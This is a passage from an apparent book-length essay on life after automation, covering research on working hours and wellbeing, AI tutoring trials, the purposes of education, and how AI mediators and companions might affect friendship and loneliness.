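Machines might leave some jobs, and people could share them, as Keynes imagined. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked how much paid work a person needs for their mental health. They used British surveys of 84,993 people aged 16 to 64, taken between 2009 and 2018, to track how each person's mental health changed as their hours changed. For people who had been unemployed or outside the labour market, one to eight hours a week was enough to bring a significant benefit. For most groups, working more than that, up to 48 hours, made little further difference.

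The detailed results are less consistent. In their summary of the project, *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health*, Kamerāde, Balderson and colleagues (2020) report that women who had been unemployed improved significantly only above 20 hours a week, and that the mental health of men who had been outside the labour market improved only above 32. They suspect this is because of British benefit rules, which penalise some people for working more than 16 hours a week. Comparing the same people over time also can't rule out that some took a job because they had started to feel better.

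Furlough separated having a job from doing the work even more sharply. During the pandemic, the British government paid 80 per cent of furloughed employees' wages and at first barred them from doing any work for their employers. Kamerāde and colleagues found that furloughed workers' mental health was about as good as that of people who kept working full time. People who lost their jobs had worse mental health, even after allowing for household income. This suggests that belonging to a workplace protects people's mental health even when they do no work there. But these were a few unusual months, and most furloughed workers could hope to go back.

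In data from 35 European countries, Kamerāde and colleagues found that workers' mental health depended much less on their hours than on whether the work felt meaningful, colleagues got on, and the pace was bearable. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of European schemes, concludes that cutting the working week to 30–35 hours on full pay tends to improve health, but that the evidence needs to be stronger.

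All these people lived in countries where most adults had jobs. Working eight hours a week may help there mainly because a person who does it, and her neighbours, see her as employed. If so, a society that shared out its last jobs could keep most of the benefit. It is much harder to say what would happen if no jobs were left.

### Danaher's case against jobs

John Danaher, who defended a life of games, also argues in *Automation and Utopia* that we should welcome the loss of jobs. He defines work as activity done for pay or in the hope of it, which is what "job" means here. He argues that the labour market in rich countries has settled into a pattern that is bad for many workers and that few can escape. He doesn't object to effort or service.

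Employers control what workers wear and say, and increasingly monitor their keystrokes. Large firms pass work to contractors, which leaves the people who do it without secure jobs. Much of the reward goes to those at the top. Jobs also take up unpaid time, which workers spend commuting, recovering and worrying about the week ahead. In large international surveys, most employees say they don't feel engaged by their work.

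Danaher thinks this is hard to reform because so much of it follows from competition. A warehouse owner who gave staff longer breaks would have higher costs than rivals. A worker who refused to answer messages at night might lose a promotion to a colleague who answered them. Both would like the rules to be different, but neither can change them alone.

Governments can arguably improve bad jobs. They have limited hours and banned dangerous practices before, and a rule that binds every warehouse puts none at a disadvantage. Gheaus and Herzog describe many of the same faults in work as Danaher, including the weak position of people who can't afford to leave, and conclude that a just society would change the labour market. They suggest more democracy at work, direct regulation of the worst jobs, or a basic income that lets people quit. Danaher grants, in an essay for IEET, that work is one of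 the main places where people do things together.

In the German figures, average satisfaction did not change when people retired from a job, because 31 per cent became more satisfied and 31 per cent less. It should have risen if jobs made most people's lives worse, and fallen if jobs were essential to a good life. These retirees were all over fifty and had accepted retirement, but the figures suggest that Danaher is right about some people's jobs and wrong about others'. They also suggest that a basic income would suit both groups better than abolishing jobs or protecting them all, because it lets people choose whether to have a job.

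### Children, pensioners and freeloaders

Bostrom's simpler argument is that many people already live well without jobs. On the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* in 2026, he pointed to young children, who play, invent things and spend time with friends. He also pointed to retired people with enough money and perfect health, who travel, play golf and see their grandchildren.

The AI Philosopher, a blog, calls this ridiculous and argues that an adult who takes all his life and never gives is a freeloader, however rich his society is. Children can play only because adults work to keep them fed and warm, and everyone expects them to do their share later, while pensioners have already done theirs. When the blogger joined a college fraternity, thirty new members had to clear the tables and mop the floors every night, and anyone who shirked could expect the others to shun him.

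This objection combines a point about fairness with a point about what makes a life good. The point about fairness depends on someone else having to do the work. A student who skips the mopping leaves more for the other twenty-nine, but if a robot mops, his laziness makes no extra work for them and they have little to resent. Fairness would still matter if machines did most jobs but some people were still needed, say for night shifts in hospitals. Those people could reasonably ask why everyone else was free not to work. The others would owe them at least good pay, and perhaps should take turns working those shifts.

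Even under full automation, a person who never does anything for anyone is plausibly missing part of a good life. Bostrom's examples support this more than he seems to notice. He lists looking after grandchildren with golf, but grandparents who do it contribute a great deal and would probably be hurt by the comparison. The AI Philosopher is wrong to claim that people value only what they earn, since people value sunny days and their mothers' love without earning them.

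Children are a weaker example, because part of what makes a childhood good is that it prepares the child for adult life. Ruth's son enjoys pretending to run a shop. If he were forty and his whole life consisted of similar games, arranged and supervised by something much cleverer than he was, he might be cheerful, but few parents would hope for that life for their child.

Pensioners are better evidence, and the German study bears on whether they need to have earned their retirement through work to be satisfied. After adjusting for other differences, Hetschko and colleagues found that people who had been unemployed in their last years before retirement were no less satisfied as pensioners. But most of them had worked for many years before that, so this is weak evidence about people who never had a job.

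### When the helper has to be human

If giving matters, people need something to give that others still want from them. One way to identify it is to suppose that a machine produces an equally good result and ask whether the recipient has lost anything.

Whether people prefer to be cared for by a human depends on the task. An old man who can no longer wash himself may prefer a machine to a stranger, or even to his daughter, because a machine can't be embarrassed. Even kindness isn't always better coming from a human: Amodei's sister preferred Claude's manner to her doctors'. But the old man would still want his daughter to visit, because a machine can't replace a particular person who chose to come.

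Some volunteering, such as work at food banks, exists only because of a shortage, and nobody should want to keep food banks open to give the volunteers a purpose. Other volunteers visit prisoners, coach children or sit with the dying, and people would still need company if goods were abundant. Kamerāde and colleagues cite evidence that voluntary work can be good for unemployed people's mental health, even when it doesn't help them find a job. But the benefit to a man who visits a lonely widow depends partly on her wanting him there and on his caring whether she does. She would be less pleased to see him if she learned that he came on his doctor's advice.

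Craft is different because what a potter makes can be separated from her. A machine could copy her bowl so exactly that no one could tell the two apart. The copy would be just as good for someone who only needed a bowl, but not for someone who wanted the one a friend had made. The potter may also care about making the bowl well whether or not anyone admires it. Sinnicks and Reeves (2024), in *Recognition, Craft and the Elusiveness of 'Good Work'*, object for a similar reason to theories that base good work on the esteem of others.

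If ten thousand people in Leeds took up pottery, most of them would soon struggle to find anyone who wanted their bowls. Personal attention is less likely to be oversupplied, because each hour of undivided attention takes an hour of someone's time. If every adult paid for two hours of it a week, as a music lesson, a haircut or a long talk, that would create an average of two hours' paid work a week per adult. This falls within the one to eight hours that helped most people in the British study. The work would be unevenly distributed, since charming people would get more bookings than shy people, and some customers would choose an AI. But better machines would not eliminate the demand as long as people wanted human contact as well as the service.

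### Work that nobody has to do

In October 2020, a pilot scheme in Marienthal's municipality began to offer something close to work designed for the worker. It offered a job to everyone there who had been unemployed for more than nine months, and nobody lost benefits for declining. Kasy and Lehner, who evaluated the scheme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), describe jobs fitted to each person, in childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry, including some projects that participants had thought up themselves. They compared matched people assigned at random, and also compared the municipality with similar ones. Taking part improved people's finances and their well-being in other respects, but not their physical health.

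In their 2022 version, Kasy and Lehner also found that people who were due to join but hadn't started already reported better well-being, status and social inclusion than similar people in other towns. Some of that may have been relief at the prospect of a wage, but the result fits the German finding that people's standing with others matters a good deal.

With a secure income, people could turn down pointless or degrading tasks and leave bullying managers. Not everyone would stop working. The Americans in the cash trial worked only a little less, though they knew the money would end. In Britain in 2019, 85 per cent of part-time workers in the public sector and 70 per cent in the private sector said they did not want full-time work. Kamerāde and colleagues interviewed 40 people who had chosen short hours, mostly for reasons other than childcare. Some chose shorter hours because of bad experiences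 at work, and many wanted more freedom. They used the time to volunteer, exercise, rest and look after friends and relatives. A sample of 40 people who could afford to work less does not represent the whole country.

A secure income wouldn't replace the schedule that a job imposes. Jahoda thought that people tend to be idle unless somebody else sets them a goal. But people other than employers can do that. If Ruth has promised to coach twelve nine-year-olds at ten o'clock on Saturday, and they want her rather than a robot, she will have to get up in time.

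## Education for everyone, and what it would be for

Ruth's son has about nine years of school left, and when he asks why he has to go, adults usually mention jobs. AI could make that answer obsolete, while also making his lessons much better by giving him his own tutor.

### Bloom's two sigmas

Rich families have long hired private tutors, and many people hope that AI will give every child one that is expert and never loses patience. They often cite *The 2 Sigma Problem*, a 1984 paper by the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It reports experiments in which two of his doctoral students compared ways of teaching children probability or map-making over about three weeks. Some children learned in a class of about thirty, and others had a tutor to themselves or shared one with one or two other children. The average tutored child scored higher than 98 per cent of those in the ordinary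 class.

No country could pay for a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked researchers to look for cheaper methods that worked as well. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria* presents AI chatbots as a chance to reach his ideal forty years later.

Sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Researchers divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation to get an effect size, which lets them compare results from different tests. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.3 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and Bloom's 2.0 moves her to about the 98th.

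Later reviews found much smaller effects. In 2011 Kurt VanLehn put the average effect of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations, which takes an average pupil to the 79th percentile. In 2020 Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring programmes and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take that pupil to the 64th percentile. Kraft, Schueler and Falken reported in 2024 that the effects were a third to a half as big in the trials that most resembled large American programmes judged by standardised tests.

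Part of Bloom's figure came from giving the tutored children regular quizzes and having them correct their mistakes before moving on. Bloom reported that whole classes taught this way without tutors gained about one sigma. The tests also covered a short topic the children had just studied, where large gains are easier to achieve than across a year of maths.

Researchers still cite Bloom's figure. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) cite his result and then the 2020 review as confirmation that tutoring works, without mentioning that the review's effect is less than a fifth as large. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* also repeats the figure, although its own comparison of pharmacy students who did and didn't use an AI tutor found a difference small enough to be due to chance.

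### How an AI tutor handles a wrong answer

Suppose Ruth's son writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A good tutor, human or not, starts by working out what he did, because marking the answer wrong doesn't show which mistake he made. Here he added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. If he had written 2/6, he would have found the right bottom number but forgotten to change the top ones.

The tutor then picks a task that exposes his mistake. It might ask him to use his method on 1/2 + 1/2. He gets 2/4, or a half, which would mean that two halves of a pizza make half a pizza. Once he sees that something is wrong, the tutor can give a hint, perhaps by asking how many sixths there are in a half. It doesn't tell him that the answer is 5/6 until he has had a proper try. Finally, it sets another sum without help, and goes back a step if he gets it wrong.

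Older teaching programs did some of this by choosing each exercise from a bank of thousands. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, can also respond to a child's own explanation in ordinary words. But a chatbot usually just gives the answer unless someone has instructed it to behave like a tutor. If the child types in the sum, it will give him 5/6, and he can copy it down.

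### What happened in the trials

The best-known success is a Harvard trial with 194 undergraduates, published in 2025 by the physicist Gregory Kestin and colleagues. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half started in class and half started with the tutor. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, in slightly less time.

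Kestin's class was a demanding comparison because, according to the American broadcaster KQED, he doesn't give traditional lectures. His students first work on problems together, and he gives them feedback as they go. He gave the AI tutor the same activities and his prepared feedback notes, and instructed it to let students try a problem before it revealed the answer. So the trial compared two versions of the same carefully designed lessons, and students who got the notes at their own pace did better. The trial covered only two lessons at one of the world's most selective universities, with a test straight afterwards.

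*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result from a study of nearly a thousand maths pupils at a large Turkish high school. Some pupils practised with something close to ordinary ChatGPT, others with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and the rest without AI. The study covered four ninety-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

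During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that pupils who had used the hint-giving version only matched those who had worked on their own. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the extra success in practice led to no measurable gain in learning.

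The World Bank's trial in Benin City, Nigeria, is the most hopeful for poor countries. In mid-2024, De Simone and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary pupils, usually about 15 years old, at nine state schools to an after-school English programme. Of those who were interested, 657 won a place by lottery and 671 did not. The winners could attend twelve ninety-minute sessions over six weeks, where they worked in pairs with a free chatbot. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and walked round the room.

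In the final test, pupils with places scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, which would take an average pupil to the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the ordinary school exam, which covered the whole year. These are good results compared with the median effect of 0.10 in a review of education trials in poorer countries, cited by De Simone and colleagues.

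However, only 64 per cent of the pupils with places and 50 per cent of those without sat the final test. The researchers still found a gain after making cautious adjustments for the missing pupils. The other pupils also got no extra lessons, which is a harder problem. Eighteen additional hours of English with a teacher in the room might have helped even without the computers, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

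De Simone and colleagues also say that the six weeks produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling. That figure is so high mainly because pupils there usually learn so little in a year. They estimate a gain of 0.031 standard deviations for each session attended, and extrapolate from this to two sessions a week for 36 weeks. Those 72 sessions would produce a gain of 2.23 standard deviations, slightly more than Bloom's two sigmas. But nobody has tried 72 sessions, and the calculation assumes that the last would teach as much as the first, which may not be true.

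### Twenty good studies, then fifty-two

Most research on AI in education doesn't test whether pupils learn more. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 818 papers relevant to schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence. Fourteen of these were about students using AI themselves, and none of the fourteen took place in an American school.

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues in the same Stanford group published an update that added 32 studies that had appeared by the end of June, bringing the total to 52. Neither the Harvard trial nor the Nigerian one is among them, possibly because the group draws mainly on an online archive of papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The table shows some of the larger trials in the update.

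| Place | Learners | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in grades 7–8 | Guided pairs of pupils through half their maths lessons for eight weeks | Effect size of 0.26, larger for pupils who were already good at maths |
| Taiwan | 770 high-school pupils | Chose the order of programming exercises from each pupil's behaviour, while other pupils had the same tutor and a fixed order | Effect size of 0.15 on an exam without AI |
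| United States | 6,997 pupils in grades 6–8 | Gave hints and explanations during maths practice | Slower practice and no overall gain on a later test |
| Germany | 391 pupils in grades 10–11 | Gave feedback on English essays in place of a teacher | No significant difference from teachers' feedback |
| Turkey | 28,833 students on an online university course | Sent personal messages with feedback and study advice | Slightly better midterm marks, no significant change in final exam scores |

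Everyone in the Taiwanese study had a chatbot, so the result isolates the effect of the tutor choosing the next task. The gain would take an average pupil to the 56th percentile. The American trial is the largest in schools, and it tested the kind of AI tutor many people have in mind, one that a child can ask for help. The tutor did a little better in a version where pupils had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. It improved their answers to one question of a kind they had practised, but not their results on the broader test.

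Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether any of these gains last. A few studies tested students again after days or weeks, but a parent choosing a school wants to know whether the gains last for years.

Many of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much less capable than newer models. Results might improve as the models do, but *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled earlier studies of university students and found no significant difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the extra ability. Ruth's son needs a tutor that can keep him working on fractions when he would rather stop, and that doesn't require the ability to win a mathematics prize.

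### Tools that teach and tools that do the work

Pupils are unlikely to learn much from a tool that does the thinking an exercise was meant to make them do. Walker and colleagues describe a test of this, based on 3.2 million answers on an American maths website. Some problems were text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others used graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. When they later answered questions under supervision, their odds of getting the text problems right fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems.

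In a smaller study of 85 Brazilian business students, those who used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation spent 3.2 hours on it, while those who worked without ChatGPT spent 5.8. In a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had worked without ChatGPT understood the subject better. Saving 2.6 hours is a gain for someone who only needs the presentation, but a loss for a student who was supposed to learn by making it.

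Withholding the answer doesn't always help students learn. In an online experiment with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those whose chatbot offered encouragement and hints first. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students studied a text for an exam with prize money. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone first.

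One explanation is that the students in these two experiments were trying to learn, so they read the explanations. A fifteen-year-old who wants to finish a worksheet before lunch has less reason to read them. Another trial, of American undergraduates, is consistent with this explanation. Students who mainly asked AI to explain an unfamiliar subject kept more of their gains when they later wrote without it than those who mainly asked it to draft their essays. But the students chose how to use AI, and keener ones may have asked for more explanations.

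*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* draws on a mentoring programme for disadvantaged pupils in which the rules forbade the AI to give answers. It similarly suggests that the rules and the setting may matter more than the model.

Pupils are poor judges of what teaches them. The Turkish pupils who had access to AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In an English study of 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, which Fesler and colleagues include, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered more than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. A school that chose its software by asking pupils would probably choose badly. It would learn more by taking the software away for a few weeks and then setting pupils a problem they had not seen before.

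### Getting the tutor to the child

Even if an AI tutor cost almost nothing, it could fail to reach the children who need it most. The Nigerian programme ran only in schools that already had a computer room. Even there, power cuts and lost internet connections were common, and many pupils spent the first weeks struggling to create an account. Some children from poorer homes had barely used a computer before, if at all.

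Pupils at every level gained in Nigeria, but those from better-off families and those who already had higher marks gained more. Stronger pupils also gained more in Sierra Leone. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a tutor for everyone could raise standards but also widen the gap between children. Machines could make tablets and solar panels cheap, which would help close part of that gap. Even a phone can help a good deal where children have little else. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Ghana in which children who had a phone for an hour a week, with a maths tutor on a messaging app, gained 0.36 standard deviations.

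Language is another obstacle. Fesler and colleagues note that many tools work best in English and may give worse or biased help to pupils still learning it. A child whose family speaks a language with little written material online may have to learn another language before she can use an AI tutor.

Cheap hardware doesn't make a child want to use the tutor. In Benin City, only 52 per cent of eligible pupils expressed interest, and those who won places attended 72 per cent of the sessions on average. In rich countries, many children already have the technology but don't always use it to learn. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of American middle and high school pupils said they used AI for school, but many of them may be using it to do their homework for them rather than to tutor them.

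Teachers can help with this. In Benin City they trained for three days, kept pairs of pupils on topic and led a discussion at the end. In Sierra Leone they set the aims of each lesson. AI can also help people teach. In one American trial with 900 human tutors, a program suggested what tutors might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of low-rated tutors.

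A Turkish trial shows how this can go wrong. It involved 193 school teachers, some of whom were given a chatbot. They mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they barely edited. Their pupils weren't told about the chatbot, but became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores stayed the same, though they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Many of the teachers seem to have let the chatbot decide what to say to a particular child, whereas tutors in the American trial received suggestions and made that decision themselves.

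Most researchers have studied one student alone with a chatbot, so they know little about AI that helps children learn together. Classmates would still matter even if every child had a tutor. Ruth's son learns from the other twenty-nine children in his class how to lose an argument and how to explain something to a friend who is stuck. But some children have good reasons to dread their classmates, and a bullied child might learn far more at home.

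### Why learn what the AI already knows?

Suppose these problems were solved, and every child had an excellent tutor and a good teacher. Ruth's niece Hannah is fourteen and has a geometry test on Friday. Nobody expects her to need a job, and she asks why she should learn what the AI already knows.

Bastani and colleagues' answer for today is that AI makes mistakes and people need enough knowledge to catch them. This reason becomes less convincing as AI improves. Few people learn long division to check their calculators. Hannah needs a reason that would hold even if the AI were always right.

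Exam grades are partly a positional good, because employers use them to compare applicants. Giving up that part of their value would be no loss. Researchers describe a tutor's effect in percentiles, which are also relative. If tutoring raised every child's score by 0.3 standard deviations, the average child would know more but still be at the 50th percentile. Without employers to impress, pupils could stop studying merely to stay ahead of one another, but some could lose their only reason to study.

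**Understanding for its own sake.** In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy to draw a square with twice the area of another. The boy doubles the sides and sees from the drawing that this makes the square four times as big. After more questions, he finds that he has to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. If Socrates had told him this at once, the boy would have had the correct answer without seeing why it was correct.

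An AI that knows this can give Hannah the answer, but she won't understand it until she follows the reasoning herself. If understanding the world is one of the things that make a life good, as many objective-list theorists believe, then better machines don't weaken her reason to learn. She may reply that she doesn't care about squares. That is a fair reason to skip any one subject, since nobody has time to understand everything, but a weaker reason to skip them all, because people seldom know what they will find interesting until they have learned a bit of it. Schools therefore have a good case for introducing Hannah to geometry, but not for making her do it every week until she is eighteen.

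One purpose of education could be to let children choose their own lives. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices that a child is too young to make. He discussed a 1972 US Supreme Court decision that let Amish parents take their children out of school at about fourteen. The schooling those children got was adequate for life on an Amish farm but much less useful to a child who might later want to be a doctor.

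In a post-work society, Hannah wouldn't need qualifications to leave a life she disliked, but she would need to know that other lives existed and be able to judge them. The AI could describe a thousand of them, but the choice wouldn't be hers if she accepted its first suggestion because she had no idea how to question it. She could object that a free tutor will be available at any age, so she can skip geometry now and learn it later if she wants to. She may be right about geometry, but her argument is weaker for reading, or for concentrating on something difficult for an hour. She would need those to learn the rest, and an adult who has avoided them for years may not want to start.

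**Citizenship.** Hannah will be able to vote in four years, and she may one day sit on a jury. Her ignorance in either role could harm other people, so it is less of a private matter than whether she enjoys geometry. She could ask the AI how to vote, but if everybody did that, whoever controlled the AI would have great power over elections. She can't notice that a summary of a war has left out one side unless she already knows something about the war or knows how to find a second account. Voting would also matter more if workers could no longer gain influence by going on strike.

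A sceptical fourteen-year-old would be right that her one vote will almost certainly change nothing, but, as with litter, the harm comes when most people reason that way. Citizenship is a reason to teach history, statistics and how to argue with people one disagrees with, but a weak reason to teach trigonometry or the French subjunctive.

**Skill in leisure.** Aristotle thought children should learn music because it would help them spend their free time well, but he wanted them to stop short of professional standards. Bertrand Russell proposed a four-hour working day in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness* and said education should give people tastes that would let them use their leisure intelligently. Most of the pastimes people enjoy are dull for beginners. Somebody has to get a child through the first year of the violin, and people who have never been through a year like that may be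 left with only the easiest pastimes.

People need not give up the violin because AI plays it better, any more than they need give up chess. Hannah could object more convincingly that schools often spoil the activities they teach. Plenty of adults dislike poetry or running because a teacher once graded them on it. It is also somewhat snobbish for officials to decide that chess is a good use of an afternoon and video games are not. Schools could avoid some of this by letting pupils try many activities without marks and drop the ones they dislike.

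The best reasons for making Hannah learn things against her will are citizenship and the ability to choose a life, because other people would suffer from her ignorance, or she would suffer later from a decision she made at fourteen. The value of understanding and leisure is a better reason to offer her a lot and let her choose than to compel her. A school run this way would require less than most schools do now, and would probably spend more time on music, sport and discussion.

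It's less clear that children would work hard there. Some adults study without any prospect of a job. In Britain, the University of the Third Age has hundreds of thousands of members, mostly retired, who teach each other subjects such as Latin and geology and award no qualifications. But they chose to join, and most of them learned to study at schools that had exams. Hardly anyone has tried to teach a whole generation of teenagers who know that nothing they learn will earn them a living.

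The trials of AI tutors don't help much with this, since most measured progress in subjects such as maths, English and programming over weeks or months. Most would count a tutor as a success if it raised Hannah's geometry score by 0.3 standard deviations, even though it left her hating geometry and so failed by almost any of the aims above. Arguments about the purpose of education also persuade few fourteen-year-olds to do their homework. Hannah is more likely to do hers because her friends are doing theirs, or because she likes Mr Okafor and he will ask her about it on Friday.

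## Better human relationships

Hannah does her geometry because Mr Okafor will ask about it on Friday, which is one of the smaller ways people help each other. Amodei thought most of the meaning in life after AI would come from human relationships, but neither he nor Altman described how those relationships might improve.

Human relationships could improve in several ways. People could spend more time with their friends and families, quarrel less, or understand each other better. Loneliness could also become less common. That is different from people spending more time together, because psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the contact a person has and the contact they want. Someone can therefore be lonely at a crowded party, or live alone without being lonely. These improvements don't always go together. A family could quarrel less by seeing each other less, for example. Some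 conflict is also good for people, because, as the writer Holden Karnofsky points out, sharing it can bring them closer.

### Why Ruth can't swap Leila

Ruth has known Leila for twenty years. Leila gives her lifts, makes her laugh, and sat with her all night in hospital when her son was born. Ruth could in principle get lifts, jokes and company from somebody else. But if the friendship is also valuable for its own sake, she would lose something by replacing Leila.

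Suppose Ruth has a friend, Leila, and a new neighbour, Priya, who is funnier and kinder than Leila and has a bigger car. If Ruth valued Leila only for what Leila provides, she should switch to Priya, just as she would switch to a better phone. Most people would think that someone who reasoned this way had never really been Leila's friend. Likewise, Robert Nozick argued in 1989 that a person who loves someone doesn't transfer that love to a stranger with the same qualities, or even better ones.

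This is puzzling because Ruth likes Leila for her wit and kindness, and Priya has more of both. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that our reason to care specially about a friend is our relationship with her, including its history. Priya wasn't at the hospital, and even a perfect copy of Leila, with all her memories, wouldn't be the person who stayed up that night.

Some philosophers object to this view because Ruth cares about Leila, not about their friendship. Shared history also can't fully explain friendship. Ruth and Leila had no history when they met, and if Leila became cruel, twenty years together wouldn't oblige Ruth to put up with it. Friends' qualities help explain why friendships begin and why some should end, but history better explains why Ruth shouldn't replace Leila while things are going well.

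If Kolodny is roughly right, machines could supply any number of charming personalities but not Ruth's twenty years of friendship with Leila, so old friendships would remain scarce even if material goods were abundant. But they aren't positional goods, because Ruth's friendship doesn't leave anyone else with less.

### Friends and long lives

The best-known evidence about the benefits of relationships comes from the Harvard Study of Adult Development. In 1938 researchers began following 268 Harvard undergraduates, and a separate project soon began following 456 boys from poor parts of Boston. The combined study has asked these men about their health, work and marriages for over eighty years. Robert Waldinger, its director, says the men's satisfaction with their relationships at 50 predicted their health at 80 better than their cholesterol levels did.

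All the original participants were white American men, and researchers couldn't randomly assign them good or bad marriages. A man's heavy drinking, for example, may ruin both his marriage and his health. Larger studies also lack random assignment, but they show that the pattern extends beyond Boston. In 2010 Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues pooled 148 studies of more than 300,000 people and found that those with stronger social relationships had about 50 per cent higher odds of surviving the follow-up period.

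The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection reported in 2025 that about one person in six is lonely, and linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year. Researchers make estimates like this by combining the number of lonely people with their extra risk of death, so the figure is right only if loneliness causes that extra risk. Some of it may instead come from illness, which can also make people lonely by keeping them at home.

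The commission found that loneliness was more common in poor countries, at about 24 per cent, than in rich ones, at about 11 per cent. This is surprising because people in poorer countries tended to report more meaning in their lives in the Global Flourishing Study. A mother in a Kenyan village may be sure of her purpose and still miss the sons who left to find work in Nairobi. If such separations explain some of the loneliness, getting richer might help by letting more families stay in one place.

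### Time for each other

AI could give people more time together by taking over their chores and jobs. But free time alone may not bring people closer, as the jobless and very poor villagers of Marienthal found. Researchers now have some evidence about a much smaller change, the time people save by using a chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that people who gave up chatbots saw their friends more, which suggests that chatbots were not already freeing time for friends. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants on their computers. Most participants normally used AI to get things done, and a fifth had never used it for social purposes.

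In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the people who stopped using AI for two weeks saw more people in person than the other group did. They also became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. Mood and working hours did not change significantly.

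Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Asking a friend how to get wine out of a carpet is less efficient than asking AI, but it might lead to an hour's conversation. Others said they had spent less time on their devices. But 42 per cent described little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, which may have influenced their answers.

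We can't learn much from the experiment about a fifteen-hour working week, which would free far more time than AI help with emails does. But it does show that AI can remove small reasons for people to talk to each other, even when nobody uses it as a friend. In a post-work society, Ruth would have more time for Leila but would need her for fewer things. They might have to arrange to meet, rather than seeing each other because a boiler broke.

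### A mediator who hears both sides

AI might also help people who disagree. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion. The system worked with small groups of British people on questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

Each member of the group wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The program chose the draft with the best predicted support. Members then criticised that statement, and the program used their criticisms to write a new one.

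Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Their views also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on the study's measure of agreement. The revised statements took account of criticism from the minority as well as the majority's views. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

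A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The members also dealt with the machine rather than with each other, so they could agree on a paragraph about voting without getting to know anyone. Suppose Ruth and her brother disagree about whether their mother should move into a care home. A program could find a plan both would accept, but if they are really quarrelling about who has visited her more, they would still need to talk about that.

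An AI coach is easier to arrange than an AI mediator, because only one person has to agree to it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) acknowledges that a well-designed companion might help people think through problems with others and handle them more maturely. A woman could practice a difficult conversation with her brother before she phones him, for example. But the coach would have only her side of the story. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which AI advice flattered people more than human advice did, and other research in which it made them less inclined to act for someone else's benefit. If the coach tells her she has done nothing wrong, the phone call will probably go worse. A human friend can flatter her too, but a friend who has met her brother doesn't have to rely only on her account of him.

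### A week of feeling heard

AI companions, conversational AIs used for friendship, romance or emotional support, can make a lonely person feel better, at least for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend fifteen minutes chatting to a companion, chatting to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after either kind of chat and rose by 5 points among people who did nothing. Only about fifty people did each kind of chat.

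In a longer experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week. The 314 people who finished were about 6 points less lonely after a chat than before it. But loneliness also drifted down over the week among 362 people who only answered the daily questions, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the relief from each chat built up. Another experiment suggested that much of the relief came from feeling that the chatbot listened with attention, empathy and respect.

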